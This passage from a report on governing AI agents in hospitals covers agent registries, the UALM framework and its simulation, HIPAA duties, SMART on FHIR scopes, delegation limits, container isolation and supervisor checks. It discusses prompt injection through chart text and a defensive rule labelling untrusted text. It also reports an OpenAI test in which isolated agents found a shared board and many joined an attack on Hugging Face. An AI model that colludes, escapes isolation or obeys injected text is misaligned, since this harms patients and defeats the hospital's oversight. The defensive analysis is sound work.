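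In organizations where a chief AI officer oversaw AI strategy, 73% of respondents reported unapproved deployments, compared with 54% under a chief information officer and 44% under a chief information security officer. Imprivata's report suggests that dedicated AI leaders may find more of the unapproved deployments that already exist. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since only 250 respondents were split among these groups.

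In a seemingly more reassuring survey by another security vendor, Semperis, about 66% of healthcare respondents said their organizations register, authenticate and authorize AI identities, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*. Both results can be true, since an organization can have a registration process that some departments skip. But neither survey can include agents that respondents don't know about.

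To find such agents, Rush first checked its existing contracts for AI components, then asked staff to disclose what they had deployed. Gautney said voluntary disclosure worked well for building an inventory. A hospital can also list every active credential in its EHR and look for those that match no registry entry, though this won't reveal an agent that works under a doctor's own login.

### The Unified Agent Lifecycle Management framework

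Prakash and colleagues combine the registry, the retirement process and several other controls in a framework called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM). It has five layers:

1. **Identity registry:** each agent's owner, clinical scope and digital certificate.
2. **Coordination:** rules for settling conflicts between agents.
3. **Context and memory:** limits on the patient data that an agent can retrieve and how long it keeps them.
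4. **Guardrails:** automatic checks on actions, supervisor agents and a kill switch.
5. **Lifecycle:** control of changes, an expiry date for every agent, and automatic cancellation of credentials at retirement.

The coordination layer would settle the conflict between the bed agent and the medication agent. In Prakash and colleagues' example, a discharge-planning agent can't override a medication-safety agent while a clinical risk is unresolved.

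The layers are based on a quick review of standards and research, and were tried out in informal conversations with healthcare IT and security leaders. Seven indicators measure progress, with limits set for four levels of maturity. Level 1 is ad hoc, and the table gives the limits for the other three.

| Indicator | Level 2: managed | Level 3: integrated | Level 4: optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | at least 80% | at least 95% | at least 99% |
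| Median time to cancel credentials | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less |
| Tool calls with a recorded policy decision | at least 60% | at least 85% | at least 95% |
| Agents running without an active owner or approval | 10% or less | 5% or less | 2% or less |
| Workflows limited to the minimum necessary patient data | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 95% |
| Agents outside their approved configuration | 15% or less | 8% or less | 3% or less |
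| Incidents per agent per month | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.02 or less |

A hospital reaches a level only when it meets all seven limits. The limits come from expert judgment, regulatory expectations and assumptions, so a hospital has no evidence that patients are safer at 0.10 incidents than at 0.12. Some limits are also generous. At Level 2, for example, half of all retired agents could still have valid credentials more than a week after retirement.

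The first four indicators are fairly easy to calculate from a good registry and logs. The incident rate is harder to interpret, because a hospital that searches more thoroughly for incidents will find more of them and score worse.

### What the simulation adds

No hospital has yet published results from running its agents under UALM, so Prakash and colleagues simulated three invented ones. The small hospital has 150 beds and starts with four agents, the medium one has 400 beds and ten agents, and the large one has 800 beds and 22 agents. Each goes through six months under four conditions:

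- no governance
- a registry alone
- a light version of the general AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency
- the full UALM framework

They ran each combination 1,000 times, for 12,000 runs. In each simulated month, agents could randomly drift, lose their owner, read too much patient data, duplicate or conflict with another agent, lose vendor support or face a prompt injection.

UALM cut incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance. The medium hospital had 0.12 incidents per agent per month under UALM and 0.24 under the NIST-based version. Cancelling credentials took 3.1 days under UALM and 15.5 under the NIST-based version. Yet only 18 to 21% of UALM runs reached Level 2 by the sixth month, and no run under the other conditions did. The medium hospital's averages under UALM met six of the seven Level 2 limits but missed the one for incidents.

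The ranking of the four conditions largely follows from the simulation's inputs. Prakash and colleagues assumed that UALM would detect 78 to 92% of problems when fully working, and that the NIST-based version would detect 25 to 50%. They also assumed that UALM would work at 50% of its full strength in the first month and 97% in the sixth, averaging 78% over the six months. Multiplying UALM's full detection rate by this average gives about 61 to 72%, close to the 62 to 74% that the simulation reported.

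All 105 comparisons between conditions were significant at p < 0.001, but this adds little. With 1,000 runs per group, even a small difference in the assumptions can produce such a result, and it was already clear from the inputs that the conditions differ inside the model.

When Prakash and colleagues assumed that problems were 50% more frequent and the number of agents grew twice as fast, UALM still cut incidents by 56%. This offers limited reassurance, because the extra problems also affect the hospital with no governance, so the percentage difference barely changes. Varying the detection rates of the competing approaches would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

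The test of slow adoption is more informative. When UALM stalled at about 74% of its full strength, the medium hospital had 0.186 incidents per agent per month, compared with 0.111 when adoption went as planned. The paper says that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but the loss appears smaller when calculated from its own figures. If 0.111 is 60% below the rate with no governance, that rate is about 0.28, and stalling erases a little under half of the benefit.

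The simulation also tested whether the indicators give early warning. In the medium hospital with no governance, the share of ownerless agents had a correlation of 0.60 with incidents a month later. In the large hospital, the correlation was about −0.47. Prakash and colleagues think incidents there had levelled off while the number of ownerless agents kept rising. A hospital should therefore deal with ownerless agents because nobody is responsible for them, but should not rely on their number to predict harm.

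### Watching performance after launch

An agent's configuration or behavior can drift. A hospital can detect configuration changes by comparing the running version with the registry every day, if the vendor discloses the version. Behavior can get worse even when the configuration stays the same, for example because the hospital has introduced a new note template. Somebody has to review the agent's work to notice this. Gautney said that AI fails gradually and that Rush relies on front-line staff to report when something seems wrong.

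**Sampled expert review** makes this more systematic. Each month, a pharmacist might compare 100 randomly selected lists from the medication agent with the full charts. The pharmacist should use the original notes, because the agent's summary of its sources could repeat its mistake. A small sample can miss rare errors. If the pharmacist finds no serious error in 100 lists, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, since there is about a 5% chance of seeing none at that rate (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). It therefore makes sense to add reviews of high-risk drugs such as anticoagulants.

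Control charts help to separate a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose the medication agent normally makes an error in 4% of its lists, and reviewers check 200 a month. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200), or about 1.4 percentage points. A common rule sets the alarm three standard deviations above the normal rate, at about 8.2%, so 17 errors in 200 lists would trigger it. Reviewers would not need to investigate a rise from eight errors one month to 11 the next.

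Keeping false alarms rare makes detection slow. If the error rate doubles to 8%, this chart will signal a problem in fewer than half of the months. With only 50 lists a month, it will signal in about one month in ten. Hospitals can detect problems sooner by also watching for several bad months in a row, and by immediately investigating any error that could seriously harm a patient.

In **silent running**, the agent works on live records while staff do the job as usual and never see its output. For a month, the medication agent could prepare a list for every discharge, and a pharmacist could examine each difference from the staff's list, which will sometimes be the wrong one. This method doesn't test whether doctors would catch the agent's mistakes, because they never see its drafts. It also misses some of the problems of a shared record, because the agent's text doesn't enter the chart, where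 other agents could copy its errors.

The hospital needs to retest an agent when the vendor changes its model, even if the product keeps its name. It runs the old and new versions on the same cases and looks at every answer that changed. Suppose the old version got 95 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 92. Three answers could have gotten worse, or eight could have gotten worse and five better. If the eight all involve changing doses, the hospital has found a serious problem that the total score doesn't show. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that an agent can place different orders on identical inputs, so each case needs several runs.

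Retesting works only if the contract requires the vendor to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available during the tests. Otherwise, the hospital may not find out that the model has changed until the change affects patients.

### What Inova and Mount Sinai do

Inova has evaluated more than 400 AI features, its chief data and AI officer, Jon McManus, told HealthTech (2026). Its ethics and oversight committee has 24 members, including seven physicians, leaders from nursing, legal and privacy, and representatives of patients and the community. Inova used to keep its inventory in spreadsheets and Word documents. Vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so Inova couldn't easily compare them.

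Inova now uses a platform from Signal 1, whose central registry lists all AI tools in operation or under evaluation, according to HIT Consultant. At first, staff had to choose data connections and measures for each tool from scratch. Inova and Signal 1 then developed standard sets of measures. McManus told TechTarget that these sets cover about 95% of what a tool typically needs. Staff add the rest. The 95% figure is Inova's own estimate, and Inova helped develop the product.

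For a generative tool, the measures may include whether its output is complete and whether the source material supports it. The discharge summary with the outdated apixaban dose would pass the check for support, but a check for completeness might catch the missing pharmacist's note. A measure designed for this agent, such as whether it handles changing doses correctly, would be more reliable, so the part that staff add by hand can matter a great deal.

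Mount Sinai keeps a central list of its clinical, operational and financial AI, partly to avoid duplicates, according to its *Governance and Safety*. Its AI assurance lab tests higher-risk tools for performance, bias and possible harm before the hospital deploys them. The lab uses simulated clinical workflows and continues to monitor tools after deployment, according to the lab's page.

Tracking agents and their changes takes a lot of work. Mount Sinai Health System requires any tool used in patient care, billing or employment decisions to be reviewed at least every quarter for its first 24 months. If all of its 100 or so live uses fell under that rule, staff would complete about 400 reviews a year, or nearly eight a week. For each tool, they may also have to map the workflow, design and run the tests, and set up monitoring.

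Mount Sinai is therefore testing whether Signal 1's platform can reduce the work. "We can't yet automate that full process," its chief digital transformation officer, Robbie Freeman, told TechTarget, though he said the hospital could shorten it. Signal 1's press release says that Mount Sinai "will evaluate" the platform, although its headline announces a partnership. About six weeks into the project, the lab was preparing to try the platform on four technologies, including a generative tool for messages, a predictive model and an imaging application. None of these three is clearly an agent. The hospital will compare the platform with its existing process before deciding how widely to use it.

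NewYork-Presbyterian has adopted the same platform, and its plans include AI agents. Signal 1's release lists an inventory, approval workflows, monitoring and alerts among the platform's functions, but not canceling credentials. Unless a hospital connects the platform to the system that issues credentials, marking an agent as retired on the platform doesn't end its access.

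## Limiting what each agent can read, write and reach

The systems that issue credentials, answer data requests and carry network traffic have to enforce the limits on each agent, because a registry entry only records what the agent may do. In the US, federal law sets a minimum standard for this.

### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs how hospitals, insurers and their contractors handle patient data. Its Security Rule covers how they protect electronic data, and its Privacy Rule covers who may use or share patient data, and how much of it.

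The Security Rule already applies to software. Its section on access, in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, dates from 2003 and requires a hospital to allow access only to "persons or software programs" that have access rights. The hospital must also:

- give each user a unique name or number, so that it can track what the user does
- have a procedure for getting at patient data in an emergency
- record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data
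- verify that anyone or anything seeking access is what it claims to be

Automatic logoff and encryption are "addressable" requirements. If one isn't reasonable for a hospital, the hospital must document why and use an equivalent measure where it can, according to the federal health department (HHS, 2021). Automatic logoff is meant for a person who walks away from a screen, but an agent may work all night without a pause, so a short expiry on its access token is a more useful control.

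Many hospitals let doctors override access restrictions in an emergency, and they review the overrides later. An agent with the same power could lift its own limits, so it makes sense to reserve overrides for people.

The Privacy Rule adds the minimum-necessary standard. Under eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a hospital must identify which classes of staff need patient data and which categories of data each class needs, then make reasonable efforts to limit their access to those categories. Nobody may use, disclose or request an entire medical record without a specific justification. The text refers to the hospital's workforce and doesn't mention software. The simplest way to apply the standard to agents is to treat each one as a class of staff and write down the data it needs.

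HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that the minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when a provider requests or receives data for treatment. Use inside the hospital, even for treatment, still needs a role-based policy, though the policy may give doctors and nurses access to the whole record if it includes a justification. A hospital could probably justify fairly broad read access for the medication agent in the discharge example.

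The authorization agent, by contrast, sends data to an insurer to get a drug paid for, so the hospital must limit that data to what the request reasonably needs. Since these requests are routine, a standard list of permitted data can replace case-by-case review. If the insurer wants more, the hospital may rely on the insurer's judgment when reasonable, but HHS adds that the hospital can always make its own decision. The hospital in effect gives up that decision if its agent fills in every field on the insurer's form.

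HHS is changing both rules. It published a new Privacy Rule on November 19, 2026, and hospitals must meet most of its requirements by July 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy*. HHS had proposed exempting some care-coordination disclosures from the minimum-necessary standard, but dropped the exemption after commenters warned that it would erode public confidence, National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* reported. Agents that coordinate care therefore get no new exemption.

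The Security Rule update is further off. HHS proposed it in January 2025 and planned to finish it in May 2026. The projected date is now July 2027, and the government lists the update as a "long-term action", according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) notes that this date could also change.

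According to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*, the proposal would require hospitals to keep an inventory of their technology, map how patient data moves through it, divide their networks into segments and use multi-factor authentication. It would also remove the "addressable" category. Hospitals would have to notify certain other organizations within 24 hours when a staff member's access changed or ended. In MeriTalk's summary, this duty covers only workforce members, so retiring an agent might not trigger it.

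### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can sign in under its own account or act on behalf of a clinician who has signed in. This choice affects what the agent can reach and what the hospital can find out afterwards.

The bed agent watches every ward day and night, so it suits having its own account. The hospital can switch the account off without locking anyone out, and the log records that software did the work. But no clinician's access rights limit the account, so it often has access to the records of every patient in the hospital. The log also doesn't record who wanted the work done.

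The medication agent can instead act on behalf of the doctor who is discharging the patient. It can then reach only what she can reach, and the hospital knows who started the work. But if the agent simply uses her login, the log may show her reading notes that the agent read, with nothing to distinguish her work from the agent's. It is hard to see how a hospital that allows this can track its users, as the Security Rule requires.

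A better arrangement is to link the access token to both the agent and the doctor, and to have the EHR log both names. The hospital can then search for everything the agent did for all users, or only what it did on behalf of one doctor.

Hospitals also have to decide what counts as one agent. If 40 doctors use the medication agent at the same time, 40 copies of it may be running. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that ties each running copy to one user and one task. Each copy gets its own digital certificate when it starts. By default, the platform stops a copy after five idle minutes and deletes its identity, so a certificate issued for a morning discharge can't be used that afternoon. Benkovich and Valkov developed the platform, and their paper compares its features with those of rival products but doesn't test how well it resists misuse.

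In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative with identity, authorization and security among its priorities. A month later, it had not published guidance on how to implement them, according to *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026). NIST also published a concept paper in February on how organizations should identify, authorize and audit agents, and how to ensure that nobody can later deny an agent's actions. In October, *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* (Tsipursky, 2026) still described this work as a set of questions. Neither source mentions a finished standard, so for now hospitals have to rely on standards written for ordinary apps.

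### A SMART on FHIR authorization, step by step

The main standard of this kind is SMART on FHIR, which lets an app into a health record with limited permissions. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used protocol that gives an app access to an account without giving it the password. When the doctor opens the medication agent from her patient's chart, the process goes roughly like this:

1. **Registration.** The hospital has already registered the agent with its authorization server, the system that issues access tokens. The agent has a client ID and a private key that proves its identity.
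2. **Launch.** The EHR starts the agent and gives it a code that stands for this session, including the patient whose chart is open.
3. **Request.** The agent sends the authorization server its client ID, the launch code and the list of scopes it wants.
4. **Decision.** The server confirms that the doctor has signed in and decides which scopes to grant. It can grant fewer than the agent requested.
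5. **Token.** The server issues a short-lived code, which the agent exchanges for an access token. With the token come the granted scopes, the patient's ID and the number of seconds until the token expires.
6. **Use.** The agent attaches the token to every FHIR request, and the FHIR server checks each request against it.
7. **Expiry.** After perhaps an hour, the token stops working and the agent needs a new one.

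For the medication agent, the list of scopes in step 3 might be:

```
launch openid fhirUser
patient/MedicationRequest.crs
patient/MedicationStatement.rs
patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs
patient/DocumentReference.rs
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
```

The first line requests the details of the session and the doctor's identity. In the other lines, the word before the slash sets whose data the agent can reach. `patient/` means the one patient in the session, while `user/` means everyone whose record the doctor can open. The word after the slash is the type of resource. `MedicationRequest` covers prescriptions and medication orders, `MedicationStatement` covers medicines the patient reports taking, and `DocumentReference` covers notes. Each letter after the dot allows one action (create, read, update, delete or search), so the agent can create and read prescriptions but can't change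 or delete existing ones. The filter in the last line limits test results and other observations to those from the laboratory.

An older version of the standard has only `.read` and `.write`, and `.write` includes changing and deleting. A hospital whose EHR supports only that version can't use scopes to let an agent add a prescription without also letting it delete one.

It is worth checking whether an agent has requested `offline_access`, because this scope lets it keep renewing its token after the doctor has signed out. An agent that follows up with patients for a month may need that, but one that prepares a single discharge doesn't.

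The bed agent has no doctor to launch it, so it uses a separate SMART procedure for software that runs unattended. It proves its identity with its private key and receives an access token with scopes such as `system/Encounter.rs`, which lets it read every visit and hospital stay the server makes available to it. The standard recommends that these tokens last five minutes. This limits the damage if someone steals a token but does little to restrain the agent, which can get a new one whenever it needs to.

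### Working out what an agent may do

The medication agent's scopes don't settle what it may do for this patient on this morning. That depends on four sets of permissions, and the agent may do only what all four allow:

effective permission = agent's approved scope ∩ user's rights ∩ task ∩ patient

The symbol ∩ stands for what the sets have in common. A single "no" is enough to refuse a request, as the discharge example shows:

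| The medication agent tries to | Agent's approved scope | Doctor's rights | Task: discharge medicines | Patient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read her current orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Draft a prescription for apixaban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| Make the prescription active | No | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Read a note from her old psychiatric admission | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
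| Read the orders of the patient in the next bed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |

The agent's effective permission also depends on the user. Suppose a nurse who isn't allowed to prepare prescriptions opens the same agent for the same patient. The agent's approved scopes include `patient/MedicationRequest.crs`, but the nurse's rights cover only reading and searching. The effective permission is `patient/MedicationRequest.rs`, so the agent can show her the current orders but can't draft a new one.

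The calculation for the bed agent includes no user and often no single patient, so only its approved scope and its task limit its access. That is a good reason to keep both narrow.

SMART covers most of this calculation. The client ID identifies the agent and its approved scope, the sign-in identifies the doctor, and the token is tied to a patient. But a scope can't specify the agent's task, such as preparing discharge medicines, so another part of the oversight layer has to keep track of the task and enforce its limits.

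### When one agent asks another for help

Agents also pass work to each other, which is how the authorization agent could get the medication agent to switch the patient's anticoagulant. Computer scientists would call the medication agent a confused deputy, because a caller with less authority would have gotten it to misuse its own authority.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, prevents this with a rule from older security research. An agent that delegates work may pass on some of its permissions but can never add any. The effective permission at the end of a chain is what every member of the chain has in common, leaving out anything that has expired:

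chain's permission = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Here C₁ is what the first member may do, and Cₙ is what the last member may do. Adding a member either shrinks the result or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the authorization agent has these scopes:

```
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
patient/DocumentReference.rs
patient/Condition.rs
patient/Coverage.rs
patient/Claim.c
```

`Condition` covers diagnoses, `Coverage` covers insurance, and `Claim` is the resource for sending a request to the insurer. The only permissions the two agents share are reading and searching prescriptions and notes, so when the authorization agent calls the medication agent, the medication agent can look up the apixaban dose but can't draft a prescription for a different drug. If the insurer wants a switch, the authorization agent has to tell the doctor. If she agrees, she can open the medication agent herself, which starts a new chain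 that begins with her rights.

This works only if each request includes the whole chain. Tallam notes that existing authorization software usually checks only one member of the chain, most often the latest caller. An ordinary SMART token has the same weakness, since it identifies one app and at most one user. A hospital would need extra software to pass the chain along and check it.

In a test implementation, Tallam's software calculated the reduced permissions correctly in every trial and took a few millionths of a second per decision, so speed shouldn't be an obstacle. The test covered only the permission software, and Tallam leaves a full trial with working agents to later research.

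The rule also can't stop one agent from influencing another. If the authorization agent writes in a note that the insurer prefers another drug, the medication agent may read the note an hour later and draft the switch. No agent has delegated anything, so the medication agent acts with its full permissions. The hospital needs other controls to catch this, such as a check that a change of drug has a clinical reason.

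### Where scopes are too coarse

The authorization agent and the medication agent can both read notes, so delegation doesn't protect the old psychiatric note. The scope `patient/DocumentReference.rs` gives access to all the patient's notes of this kind, however old. The standard allows filters like the one for laboratory results, but servers don't have to support every filter a hospital might want.

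Write permissions can also be too broad. The `c` in `patient/MedicationRequest.crs` lets the agent create a prescription, but draft and active prescriptions are the same type of resource, distinguished by a `status` field. Unless something checks that field, an agent that should only write drafts can create an active prescription.

A policy gate can fill both gaps. When the medication agent tries to create a prescription, the gate reads the `status` field and lets the request through only if the value is `draft`. When the agent searches for notes, the gate can narrow the search before it reaches the record. The agent might send the first of these requests, and the gate would turn it into the second:

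```
DocumentReference?patient=123
DocumentReference?patient=123&encounter=456
```

The second search returns only notes from this hospital stay. The gate should apply this limit before retrieval because a language model can't reliably ignore text it has already read. A filter on the agent's output might remove a direct quotation from the psychiatric note, but it could easily miss a sentence that the note had influenced.

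Narrow searches can miss clinically important history. If the patient had a bleeding stomach ulcer in 2019, the medication agent should know before she goes home on an anticoagulant, but a search limited to this stay might not find it. The hospital could also let the agent read the list of past diagnoses and request an older note if it gives a reason. A pharmacist should help write these rules, since a security team might not know which old notes matter.

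The gate may also need to keep a record of what an agent did earlier in a session. Tallam gives the example of an agent that reads something confidential and later tries to send a message outside the organization. Each step may be fine alone, but a gate that checks every request separately can't detect the combination. In the discharge example, a gate with this record could let the authorization agent read a sensitive note but hold its next message to the insurer until a person has looked at the message.

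These controls apply only to requests that pass through the gate, so the gate has to cover both FHIR and the custom connections that scheduling and authorization agents use.

### From reading to committed writes

An agent can have one of three levels of access to a record. **Read** access lets it look at data, **draft-write** access also lets it prepare entries for acceptance, and **committed-write** access lets it make entries that take effect at once. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a similar range, from a scribe whose every word is reviewed by a clinician to a system that changes the medication list on its own.

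Older access categories do not clearly separate the last two levels. Tsipursky notes that HHS guidance for auditors calls for organizations to define access levels such as read-only, modify or full. An agent that drafts prescriptions and one that activates them could both count as "modify", although the second is much more dangerous.

Read access has its own risks, but an agent that can only read can't put a wrong dose into the record, whereas a drafting agent can if the reviewer misses the mistake. If other agents can see the medication agent's draft, the authorization agent may also quote a wrong dose to the insurer while the prescription is still waiting for approval. Drafts should therefore be hidden from other agents by default, or carry a label that those agents' software checks.

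An agent can move up a level one action at a time. The scheduling agent might confirm appointments by itself but only draft cancellations. Tsipursky proposes recording such decisions in an "authority map" for each agent. The map would include which actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's authorization. He argues that a hospital can know an agent has access to a record without having decided whether it may message the patient or pass a task to another agent. The map could be part of the agent's registry entry.

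### Grading actions by how easily staff can undo them

*Healthcare AI Governance* (Hughes, 2026), an opinion article by an AI product manager, argues that what an agent could break matters more than what it may see. The potential damage depends on whether staff can reverse the agent's action, whether it affects a live system and how far the effects spread before a person notices. Hospitals have traditionally set access by how sensitive the data are, using minimum-necessary rules and role-based access that mainly control who may see what. Hughes argues that this isn't enough for agents.

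Hughes gives the example of an automated coding company whose software reads the chart, assigns billing codes and creates claims without anyone retyping them. By the time a person spots a wrong code, the claim may have reached the insurer. He considers a read-only credential for the live EHR less dangerous than one that can write to it.

The discharge example shows how the two ways of grading can diverge:

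| Action | Sensitivity of the data | How easily staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read her lab results | High | Nothing in the record to undo |
| Draft a prescription | High | Easily, by deleting the draft |
| Activate a prescription | High | Easily until she takes the first tablet |
| Mark her bed as free | Low | Easily until the next patient is on the way |
| Cancel a follow-up scan | Low | With difficulty once someone else has the slot |
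| Send notes to the insurer | High | Not at all |

Grading an agent's permissions only by data sensitivity overlooks the harm its actions can cause. Reading lab results would need tighter control than cancelling a scan, even though a harmless read changes nothing and cancelling the wrong scan may leave a patient waiting weeks for another one.

Hospitals still need to measure sensitivity as well as reversibility, and should apply the stricter measure when the two differ. A staff member who reads a neighbor's record does harm without changing anything. Disclosure is also often the hardest action to undo, since nobody can make an insurer forget a psychiatric history.

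The table also shows that an action becomes harder to undo as time passes, so a hospital can build in a delay before an agent's changes take effect. If the scheduling agent's cancellations take effect after 30 minutes, staff have time to stop a mistake, and a sudden batch of 200 cancellations will probably attract attention before patients lose their appointments. Delays suit routine work better than urgent prescriptions. The agent's software must also record each entry as it was before the change, or staff won't know what to restore.

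### Containing agents below the application

Scopes and policy gates control what an agent can request from the record, but not whether it can open files, run other programs or connect to the internet from the computer it runs on. Maiti's paper describes a way to restrict those actions. It covers nine agents in production at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries supply major hospital networks.

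The design has four layers:

- **Isolated containers.** Each agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and processes. Software named gVisor stands between the container and the rest of the machine and checks every request the agent's programs make to the operating system. If an agent runs a harmful command, the damage should stay inside its container.
- **A proxy for credentials.** The agent never holds passwords or access keys. It sends each request to a small neighboring program, which adds the key and forwards the request. Nobody can steal a key from an agent that doesn't have one.
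- **Allowed destinations.** Each agent can connect only to the addresses on its own list. The network blocks and logs every other attempt.
- **Labels on untrusted text.** The agent receives the sender's identity in a separate wrapper that users can't edit. Other material, such as quoted messages and the output of tools, carries a label that marks it as untrusted, and the agent's instructions tell it not to treat such text as commands.

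Isolation seems to slow agents only slightly. Maiti puts the extra delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection, while the language model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Reading files takes 20 to 40% longer, but these agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

In a hospital, the medication agent's list of permitted destinations might contain only the record system, a drug-interaction database and the company that runs the language model. The authorization agent's list would also need to include the insurer. These lists need some upkeep, because large online services often change their network addresses. They also don't limit which data an agent sends to a permitted destination. An agent with permission to contact the insurer can still send it too much, so the hospital needs the policy gate as well.

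Similarly, an agent that can't see a key can still make bad requests through the proxy that holds it. Maiti's proxy therefore also limits the number, destination and size of each agent's requests. In a related design, Benkovich and Valkov run each connector to an outside tool in its own container and give only that container the connector's key. A fault in one connector then doesn't expose the keys of the others.

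Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer because, unlike the other three, they work only if the language model follows its instructions. Labels are also hard to apply to medical records. Almost everything the medication agent reads is the output of a tool, so nearly all of it would be labeled untrusted. Yet the agent has to rely on the pharmacist's note about the dose while ignoring any commands in the same chart. If a messaging agent copies a patient's words into a note, it has to copy the label too, but an ordinary text note has no place to store it.

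The paper gives much less evidence that the design works than its abstract suggests. Maiti is a vice president at Commure, a healthcare technology company, and refers to the nine agents as "our production fleet", so this is an account of his own work. The abstract presents the four layers as deployed, but the full design appears later as a "migration target". The company was running something simpler:

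| Layer | Latest version in use, March 9, 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Separate user accounts on a virtual machine | A gVisor container for each agent |
| Credentials | Stored in files with restricted access | Held by the proxy |
| Network | Filtering of web addresses; logs of outgoing connections | A list of allowed destinations for each agent |
| Untrusted text | Written rules in the agents' instructions | The rules, plus labels and sender details |

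Even the simpler controls weren't in place everywhere. On March 11, a scan by the company's security audit agent found serious problems on three of the nine machines. One machine had 12 access credentials in a startup file. The company fixed the four most serious problems that day, but some less serious ones stayed open.

Maiti also claims to report on 90 days of deployment, but the dated steps in his paper run from February 3 to March 11, which is 36 days. To show that the design would work, he matches it against 11 case studies from an earlier experiment with the same kind of agent. He claims in the abstract that the design covers all 11, but his table assigns a defense to only nine. He doesn't report repeating the experiment with the defenses switched on.

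These agents also did different work from agents that operate in a hospital record. Their allowed destinations include a code-sharing site, a project-management tool and chat services, but no EHR. The individual techniques are well established in other industries, and a hospital has good reason to ask whether its vendors use them. It is still unknown how much these techniques would reduce harm from clinical agents.

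Containers and network rules can also fail to stop agents from communicating through a system they share. Tsipursky cites an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a message board they could all use. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators concluded that together the agents achieved things they probably couldn't have done alone. Hospital agents do very different work, but they can also leave text for each other in the patient's chart, and a list of allowed destinations can't block the chart without stopping the agents from working.

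## Checking agents' actions with rules and supervisor agents

Scopes let the medication agent draft a prescription for apixaban, but they can't stop it from drafting one at double the right dose. The policy gate also needs to check the content of a request. It can use fixed clinical rules, statistical outlier detection, a supervisor agent or a mix of these.

### Three kinds of check

| | Fixed clinical rules | Outlier detection | Supervisor agent |
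|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Coded data, such as drug, dose and kidney function | The request, plus data on many similar past actions | The request, the agent's reasons and the chart, including the notes |
| What comes out | Allow, block or escalate, with the rule that applied | A score for how unusual the action is | A judgment with written reasons |
| Speed | Milliseconds | Milliseconds for one action, but days or weeks for a gradual change | Seconds |
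| What it misses | Errors nobody wrote a rule for, and facts that appear only in notes | Errors that look ordinary | Errors it makes itself, such as misreading the same note |

This comparison is based on how the methods work, not on a trial that tested them side by side.

How fast a check must be depends on the action. A discharge prescription that already has to wait for a doctor can wait another 20 seconds for a supervisor agent. An agent that schedules appointments by phone needs a check that finishes in about a second, or one that runs after the booking and can reverse it, because the patient is waiting on the line.

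A **fixed rule** could catch the wrong apixaban dose in the discharge example:

```
IF   drug = apixaban
AND  dose = 10 mg twice a day
AND  days already taken at this dose + days prescribed > 7
THEN hold the draft and alert the prescriber
```

The patient has taken this dose for five days and the draft prescription adds 30 more, for a total of 35 days, so the gate holds the draft. The rule produces the same result every time, and the doctor can see exactly why the gate stopped the prescription.

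But the rule relies on a coded start date. Suppose the patient began apixaban at another hospital, and only a scanned letter gives the date. If the medication agent drafts the full starting schedule, with seven days at 10 mg, the rule counts no earlier days and lets the draft through. She would then take the high dose for 12 days, including the five before the draft. Somebody also has to write and maintain such a rule for every drug whose dose changes over time.

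**Outlier detection** needs no list of known errors, but it can only find actions that are unusual. A dose of 10 mg twice a day is normal for patients who have just started apixaban, so a detector that checks only the dose would pass the draft. One that checks quantity might flag the 120 tablets, if most patients go home with about 64. It wouldn't flag them if the medication agent had been making this mistake for months, because 120 would then be the usual number. Outlier detection would also flag some correct prescriptions for patients with rare conditions.

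This method is better at catching sudden changes, such as a scheduling agent that cancels 200 appointments in an hour, than gradual ones, which take longer to find. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, runs the PRECISE-AI program on medical AI whose performance declines. The program measures the time between the change in the data that causes a decline and the moment the system detects it. According to ARPA-H's *PRECISE-AI Frequently Asked Questions*, each team can set its own time window because the right answer takes longer to become known in some uses than in others.

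A **supervisor agent** can read the pharmacist's note with the full dosing schedule, which neither of the other checks would use. It has to get the note directly, because a second opinion based only on the medication agent's account would add little. Reading the chart also exposes the supervisor to prompt injection, and the text that misled the medication agent may mislead the supervisor too.

### Why most alarms are false

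Even a fairly accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a hospital's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and 50 of these would cause harm. A checker has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of harmful actions. Its specificity is 95%, so it passes 95% of harmless ones. In a day it produces:

- 50 × 0.90 = 45 true alarms, with five harmful actions missed
- 9,950 × 0.05 = 497.5, or about 498, false alarms

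In this invented example, only about one alarm in 12 is real, but the problem is general. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to one, so a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false alarms than there are harmful actions. Staff who have to check 543 alarms a day may also stop reading them carefully.

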